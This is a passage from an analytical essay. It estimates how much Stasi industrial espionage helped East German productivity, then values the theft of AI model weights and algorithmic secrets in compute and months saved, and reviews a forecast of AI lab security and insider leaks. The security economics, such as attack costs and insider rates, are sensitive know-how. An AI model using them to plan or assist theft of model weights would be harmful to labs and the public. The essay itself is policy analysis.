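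change in ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y_E) + η(R_W / Y_W − R_E / Y_E) − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + λ + π + ε

A is productivity, Y is output, and W and E stand for West and East. The left side is the change in the gap over the next three years. S is the number of stolen items, and R is the number of patent applications, which stands in for each country's own research. The θ term allows for the fact that industries further behind tend to catch up faster. λ covers lasting differences between industries, π covers events that affected every industry in the same period, and ε is what remains unexplained.

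A negative ρ means that the gap shrank after more spying, and the working paper estimated ρ at −0.049. One standard deviation, a measure of how much the flow typically varied, was 1.4 items per million euros. An increase of that size therefore changed the logarithm of the gap by 1.4 × −0.049, or about −0.069, which is close to a 7 per cent reduction in West Germany's relative lead. The published article's figure is slightly larger, at 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022).

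Glitz and Meyersson then calculated in their published article that, without any industrial spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. In their working paper's data, East German productivity was about 35 per cent of West Germany's in 1989. Reducing that figure by 13.3 per cent gives about 30 per cent without the spying, which therefore made a real difference but left East Germany far behind.

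The total is less certain than its precision suggests. A 2017 calculation by the same economists implied that the ratio would have been only about 6 per cent lower without spying, less than half the later estimate.

### Which caused which?

The Stasi didn't choose its targets at random. If it sent more informants into industries where East Germany was already about to catch up, spying would look more useful than it was. But when West German companies were inventing a lot, informants had more to steal and the gap between the two countries also grew, so spying might look useless even if it had kept East Germany from falling further behind.

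Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by looking for changes in the flow of secrets that the Stasi hadn't planned. The Stasi couldn't easily move an informant to another industry, because most had specialist training and long careers with one employer. The economists therefore predicted later flows from the industries that active informants covered in 1970, since the Stasi couldn't have placed those informants according to what East Germany would need in 1985. This gave an estimate for ρ of −0.066, somewhat stronger than the original −0.049.

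The economists also looked at informants who had supplied more than 20 items a year and then stopped, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Industries that lost such informants received fewer secrets afterwards, and their productivity suffered. The estimate this time was −0.121. It would be misleading if West Germany had caught more spies in the industries where it was about to advance fastest, but the economists found no evidence of that.

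As a further check, they tested whether the Stasi's secrets appeared to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany. East Germany didn't share the secrets with them, so any such effect would have suggested that the method was faulty. The gap didn't narrow significantly for any of them.

These checks make a real effect likely, but Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix gives some reasons for caution. It includes a stricter statistical test, suited to data on so few industries, for output per worker, a simpler measure than total factor productivity. By that test, results at least as strong as the main one would occur about 13 per cent of the time if spying had no effect. The figure is 35 per cent for the method based on old informants and 19 per cent for the one based on informants who stopped. When changes were measured over one year instead of three, the method based on departures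 suggested that spying widened the gap, although departures predicted the flow of secrets poorly in that version.

### A few good reports

Half of the Stasi's informants supplied four items or fewer, while the most productive one, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. From 1980, Stasi staff also graded the quality of the items they received. They graded about 40 per cent of the items in the sample and rated only 2.8 per cent of those, roughly 1,700 items, "very valuable".

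Those few items seem to account for much of the benefit. In the working paper, a "very valuable" item had an estimated effect about 70 times that of an average one, while the large middle categories had no clear effect. The grades weren't entirely reliable, because items the Stasi considered poor also appeared to help. The economists also had to guess many missing grades from each informant's record. Still, the published article reaches the same conclusion, so the number of documents a spy steals is a poor measure of their value.

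East German industries also gained more from stolen information when they were already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases where the gap was smallest, the estimated effect of an item was about 12 times what it was where the gap was largest. Engineers in the more advanced industries probably understood the information better. Cyberattacks have since made such thefts cheaper and more widespread, according to ITIF, an American think tank, but they don't make the stolen information easier to use.

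The gains were limited in electronics, the Stasi's main target. West Germany's productivity lead in the industry grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989, though the working paper estimates that it would have reached 562 per cent without spying.

### Less research at home

East German industries also applied for fewer patents after receiving more stolen information, according to the working paper. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information led to about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, or about half the average. Companies may have cut their own research because stolen designs were cheaper. Engineers copying an IBM computer also had less to patent, so the fall in patents may overstate the fall in useful work.

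OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying of espionage, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure, because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs and because East Germany neglected its own innovation. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to question both the Stasi's competence and its economic importance. The statistical result doesn't contradict such cases. If most of the benefit came from a small share of the reports, most operations could have been a waste of time while the programme as a whole was still worthwhile.

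The economists found almost no measurable loss to West German industry. Its productivity grew at about the same rate regardless of how much East Germany had stolen, probably because companies in the two countries hardly competed. Looking only for damage to the victims would have missed the benefit to East Germany.

### What the thieves thought they had saved

The Stasi made its own estimates, which differ enormously from the economists':

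| Estimate | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi | East German research spending saved | About 75 million East German marks |
| Former head of the Stasi's science and technology section | Yearly benefit at the end of the 1980s | More than 1.5 billion East German marks |
| Glitz and Meyersson, 2017 | Benefit to the economy in 1988 | About €4.6 billion |
| Glitz and Meyersson, 2020 | Yearly benefit | About €10 billion |

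The currencies aren't directly comparable, and the working paper doesn't give the period the first figure covers. But much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. A stolen process might spare a company a modest research project and then improve production for years. An estimate of avoided research spending counts only the first benefit. The economists' figures include the second, but they depend on a statistical model and are little help in valuing any single secret.

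By any of these estimates, spying looks like a bargain. The last head of the East German foreign intelligence service said its yearly operating budget at the end of the 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. That budget also covered political and military spying, but it may not include salaries, and it doesn't include what the country lost by neglecting its own research.

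Soviet officials kept similar accounts. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, handed over thousands of documents on how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. They showed that a government commission gathered requests from the defence industries, passed them to the spies and recorded the results. Officials also estimated that the material had saved hundreds of millions of roubles in research spending for the late 1970s.

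These accounts are valuable evidence of what the Soviet government wanted and believed it had received. The claimed savings are less trustworthy, because ministries that wanted more stolen technology had a reason to praise what they already had. They could also count as savings the cost of research they would never have done. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, which might have looked like savings when the documents first arrived.

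Some stolen technology was worse than useless. Gus Weiss, a White House adviser who worked on the American response to the Farewell documents, later wrote that the CIA had used Soviet lists of wanted technology to supply deliberately faulty chips and designs. A Soviet ministry that received them could have recorded them as money saved until the equipment failed.

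## Valuing stolen weights and algorithms in compute and months

The Stasi and the Soviet ministries valued stolen technology by the money it saved. People who forecast AI more often value it by the extra compute it is equivalent to and the months it saves the thief. These units suit a state under export controls, which may have the money for more chips but be unable to buy them.

### Effective compute

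Two laboratories with the same chips can train very different models if one has better methods. Effective compute combines the two:

E = C × A

C is the physical compute used for training, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms compared with a fixed older method. If a new technique gives the same performance for half the compute, A doubles. A laboratory with 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 3 can train as good a model as a laboratory with 300 units that uses the older method.

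An improvement that every laboratory learns about raises A for all of them and leaves the ratio between any two unchanged. For this reason Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the largest investors in compute to stay ahead even as older abilities become cheap. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Theft, unlike publication, narrows the gap between the thief and the leader, because the thief gains something the leader already has.

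### How fast algorithms improve

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size, the amount of training data and its year of publication. The effect of the year shows how much smaller newer models can be, and how much less data they need, for the same result. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so the two savings multiply. By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year.

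The estimate covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, but not the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for their threefold rate, instead measured the cost of running finished models. Anson Ho has since raised his own estimate, guessing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency improves tenfold a year if later training is included. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

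| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | Pretraining |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3× | Running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
| Epoch AI | About 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | All training |
| MIRI | About 60× | Matching an ability that an earlier model already had |

MIRI's 60-fold figure is a poor basis for valuing stolen methods, because a follower can get some of that gain by distilling an existing model, without stealing anything from inside a laboratory. The other estimates are uncertain too. Ho's original method treated all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time, and he accepts a critic's argument that this could have made progress look much faster or slower than it was.

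### A theft worth five months

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. The fivefold rate still looks plausible for the fastest-growing laboratory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so the two companies' physical compute would be growing about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold. Both companies' totals include the chips that serve customers.

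Suppose a rival has one fifth of the leader's compute and uses algorithms that are a year old, and so a third as efficient. Its effective compute is 1/5 × 1/3, or one fifteenth of the leader's. The leader was at that level 12 months ago, so the rival is 12 months behind. Now the rival steals all the leader's algorithms and can use them perfectly at once. Its effective compute rises to one fifth of the leader's, and its lag becomes:

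12 × ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 7.1 months

The theft therefore saves the rival 12 − 7.1 = 4.9 months. The stolen algorithms are a year ahead of the rival's own, but they save less than half that time because more of the leader's progress comes from compute than from algorithms, and the theft gives the rival no more chips.

The result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, but less than one might expect:

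| Algorithmic progress per year | Theft is equivalent to | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 times the compute | 3.6 |
| 3× | 3 times the compute | 4.9 |
| 10× | 10 times the compute | 7.1 |
| 60× | 60 times the compute | 8.6 |

The highest value in compute is 30 times the lowest, while the highest value in months is only 2.4 times the lowest. If algorithms improve faster, a year's worth of improvements is worth more compute, but everyone would also have made the same progress sooner.

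The example also assumes that the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If export controls stopped that growth, the rival could progress only through better algorithms. At a threefold improvement a year, it would need 12 months to make up the same factor of three. A shortage of chips limits what a thief can train, but it also increases the time that stolen algorithms save.

Aschenbrenner valued American secrets much more highly. He wrote in Situational Awareness that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and perhaps a hundred times larger. At RAND's rates, that is 10 to 20 months. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build up, and a hundredfold advantage takes more than four. He expected American laboratories to be that far ahead if they kept their secrets. Chinese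 models have instead trailed by seven months on average, which corresponds to having about one fifth of the effective compute. A rival with one fifth of the compute would be that far behind even with equally good algorithms. This suggests that two-year leads in algorithms are rare, though the secrets may still have been valuable, since Chinese laboratories may have kept up partly by copying.

### Gains that depend on scale

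The formula E = C × A treats an algorithm as equally useful to everybody. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by replacing components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. All the improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for about a decade.

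The researchers then trained transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI estimates from their graph that it was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. On that trend, a laboratory with one fifth of the larger amount of compute would gain about 13 times instead of 26. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the experiments imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

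The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total could be badly wrong. The direction of the effect matters more than the total for valuing a theft. If the stolen methods tripled the leader's effective compute but only doubled the rival's, the theft in the example would save 3.1 months rather than 4.9.

Dependence on scale can also make stolen research more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method may look unimpressive in small experiments and work well only in large ones. A laboratory with few chips can't easily identify these methods. A list of the techniques that worked in the leader's largest training runs would spare it experiments that it lacks the chips to run. The list would also stay valuable for longer because the laboratory is unlikely to discover the same techniques independently.

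The estimate also depends on how much of the progress came from better data. Ho now thinks that most of the measured progress may come from cleaner, more targeted and often artificial data rather than better algorithms. If half of a year's improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from datasets the rival didn't steal, the theft would multiply the rival's effective compute by √3, or about 1.7, and save it 2.4 months.

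### Delay and shelf life

No laboratory can use stolen methods at once. Its engineers have to understand them, adapt them to their own chips and software, and train a new model, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. Meanwhile the rival would have made some progress without the theft. In the example, it stays a year behind the leader in algorithms, so within 12 months it would have had everything it stole. The benefit left when the new model is ready depends on the delay:

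| Months from theft to finished model | Remaining gain in effective compute | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0× | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.3× | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1.7× | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.3× | 1.2 |
| 12 | None | 0 |

If the rival needs six months and can use only half of the remaining improvement, it saves 1.2 months, a quarter of the original estimate. The table assumes that the rival only copies the stolen methods. If its researchers could build on them as fast as they had been improving their own, the rival would stay ahead of its old path for longer.

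A spy who sends new methods every week could keep the rival permanently six months behind in algorithms instead of 12. After a single theft, the rival would be 12 months behind again within a year.

A secret also loses its value if others discover it. Laboratories usually learn from a finished product that something is possible and then work out how to do it. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though DeepMind had published little about it by then. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer its advance.

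The age of a secret when it is stolen can matter more than its importance. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some tests, a gain worth about ten months at RAND's rates. But a thief who took the method on the day OpenAI released o1 could have saved only the few months it would have needed to work the method out itself. A thief who took it a year earlier could have had the full benefit.

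Laboratories have made independent discovery harder by publishing less. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that new methods still spread when researchers change jobs. When more staff move between laboratories, a spy adds less to what rivals would learn anyway.

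### What stolen weights are worth

Someone who steals weights doesn't have to train anything. In the same example, the rival immediately gets a model that it would otherwise have taken 12 months to match. That advantage shrinks by a month every month, because the rival's own research would have been catching up with the stolen model anyway.

The thief's compute also limits how much work a stolen model can do. A rival with one fifth of the leader's chips can run about one fifth as many copies.

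For ordinary uses, a free model may soon be good enough. Since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A state that steals a newly released model for general office work therefore gains about four months over one that waits for a comparable free model. A lead in specialised abilities can last longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But American and British testers found it was still far behind in hacking, so an American model stolen for that purpose would have kept more of its value.

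Unreleased models are even more valuable, because people outside the laboratory can't use or distill them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes their theft as the real risk to American interests.

Weights also look attractive to steal because an attack can cost much less than training a model. RAND's study of weights puts the cost of a standard state operation at up to $10 million. If one in five such operations succeeded, each theft would cost up to $50 million on average, roughly a quarter of what Google spent on training Gemini Ultra. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, spent almost half his time protecting the file that contained the company's model weights.

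A top-priority espionage operation could have cost up to $1 billion, about five times the cost of training Gemini Ultra. Such an operation makes more financial sense now that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, although only part of that goes into any one model. These comparisons value a stolen model at what it would cost to recreate, so they overstate the gain to a thief who would soon have had an equally good model anyway.

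### When an insight outvalues a model

The same example shows when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are right that an insight can be worth more than any single model. The table gives the rival's gain in months at different times after the theft, ignoring the delay in training a new model:

| Time since theft | Stolen weights | Stolen algorithms, only copied | Stolen algorithms, built on |
|---|---|---|---|
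| At once | 12 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 months | 9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 months | 3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Stolen algorithms become more valuable than stolen weights after about seven months, but only if the rival keeps making its own improvements at its previous pace. A rival that only copies would always do better to steal the weights, as would one that needs results within six months.

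A single insight can be valuable enough to matter. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress, though their interval runs from 3.3 to 46 times. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over LSTMs at about 77 times for the training runs of 2017. An idea that someone could pass on in conversation may therefore be equivalent to multiplying a laboratory's compute by anywhere from a few times to dozens of times, and researchers can't narrow that range with confidence.

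The two kinds of theft also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, and a thief can train smaller models on a stolen model's answers without paying for access or using false accounts.

### Dean's Security Forecast

RAND left others to estimate the odds and consequences of particular thefts, and referred readers to one such attempt. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted how well AI laboratories would protect their secrets until the end of 2027. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a group of forecasters' scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The leading American company in the scenario is the fictional OpenBrain.

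Dean adapted RAND's five security levels. Weights have level 3 security, for example, if the company has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a level 3 attacker from stealing them within two months. For algorithmic secrets, he imagined ranking everything a company had learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text. The company's defence fails if more than one kilobyte of this (less than 200 words) gets out. He wrote that stealing this requires about a million times less data than stealing weights, but by his own figures of one kilobyte and two terabytes, it requires two billion times less. The larger ratio strengthens his argument that secrets are much harder to protect than weights.

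These are his main estimates for OpenBrain:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level of weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Security level of secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to important recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

The numbers are mostly Dean's judgement, informed by polls at two security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. That 78 per cent is the share of participants who agreed, not the probability of a theft, and people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

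In January 2025 a group of ten estimated a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or person under coercion, even after screening. If each researcher's risk is independent, that is about one in 280. Dean used a higher rate for OpenBrain's staff. He started at one in 200, based on the Manhattan Project, and raised it to one in 100 in 2026.

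In the scenario, China is about six months behind when it steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. At RAND's rates, a six-month lag corresponds to 3.9 times less effective compute. The theft narrows the gap considerably and prompts the American government to help secure the company. Dean gives no probability for a theft at that time. He chose a theft he considered plausible because the scenario had to follow one course of events.

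### The forecast against events

As of December 2026, the predicted date of the theft had not arrived, and nobody had announced a similar theft. An earlier theft might have stayed secret, since the workshop participants gave slightly less than even odds that the American government would find out within a month.

Dean's estimate of a six-month gap between the two countries was close to the measured average of seven. His low rating for the protection of secrets also looks reasonable. If prosecutors are right that one OpenAI engineer recorded dozens of meetings, the company couldn't reliably stop a lone insider, which RAND's level 3 requires. His rating for the protection of weights may be slightly generous. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards was not meant to stop employees with access to the weights, whom RAND includes at level 3. *Security*, a talk published by the research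 organisation FAR.AI, warned that the laboratories weren't on track to have level 5 protection available when they needed it.

The public record doesn't support the estimate of 20 compromised employees, but it can hardly refute it. Prosecutors have not shown that the OpenAI engineer worked for any government, and the government they connect him with is Saudi Arabia's, not China's.

Dean was less accurate in predicting China's own policy. He expected the country to begin merging its AI companies into a national programme around the middle of 2026 and to start guarding its weights closely. In the second half of the year, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI were still competing, and Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of leading models. This matters for the forecast because a central programme with pooled chips could run far more copies of a stolen model than any of these companies.

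The forecast also concentrates on hackers and insiders, but the transfer that American agencies documented most fully in 2026 was distillation, which requires neither. A Chinese company that gets part of a model's ability through distillation has less to gain from stealing the weights, so the scenario may overstate how much a theft would add.

### Know-how and chips

In the calculation, know-how that a thief can't copy lowers the share of stolen methods the rival can use. If the rival can use only half of them, the theft saves half as many months. Hiring an experienced researcher could raise that share, but American laboratories mostly have the advantage in hiring. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

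The objection about chips is stronger. A rival with one tenth of the leader's compute would still be ten months behind even if it stole every algorithm and used them all perfectly. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because the leader can copy its rivals too. But a rival that can't catch up can still benefit. The rival in the example saves five months whether it starts with a fifth of the leader's compute or a fiftieth, as long as its own compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the methods work equally well at its scale.

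### If AI does the research

These objections all depend on people doing most of the research. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal a model able to replace AI researchers and use it to develop its own next model. The stolen weights would then produce new insights, so the usual distinction between weights and insights would matter less. Such a model might also explain stolen code and adapt it to different chips, which would weaken the objection about know-how.

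In Dean's scenario, AI speeds up China's research by a factor of 1.5 in December 2026 and by a factor of 4 in April 2027, after the theft. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, three months of research would raise efficiency about 1.5 times at the December speed and 3 times at the April speed. After three months, the stolen model would therefore give China twice the effective compute it would otherwise have had, in addition to the model's other uses. OpenBrain, the leader, would still pull further ahead in algorithms, because its research runs at five times the normal speed in April 2027, which would raise its efficiency 3.9 times over three months.

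Real laboratories hadn't reported anything this dramatic by April 2026, when Ho wrote that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists one later sign of acceleration. OpenAI staff working on its coding tool, Codex, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. This is evidence of faster programming, which is only part of research.

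Automation would also make stolen methods outdated sooner. If research ran four times as fast, methods that now take a year to become outdated would last three months, about as long as a training run. Algorithms stolen in a single theft could be worthless by the time the thief had trained a model with them, so a spy with continuing access would be more valuable.

Chips might limit automated research as well. A thief with a fifth of the leader's compute could run only a fifth as many automated researchers, and their experiments would need some of the same chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if past progress came mainly from a few methods that work better at larger scale, it would have been much slower without the growth in compute. If so, a shortage of chips would limit stolen automated researchers just as it limited the human researchers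 they replaced. Nobody has yet tested this at the scale of a frontier laboratory.
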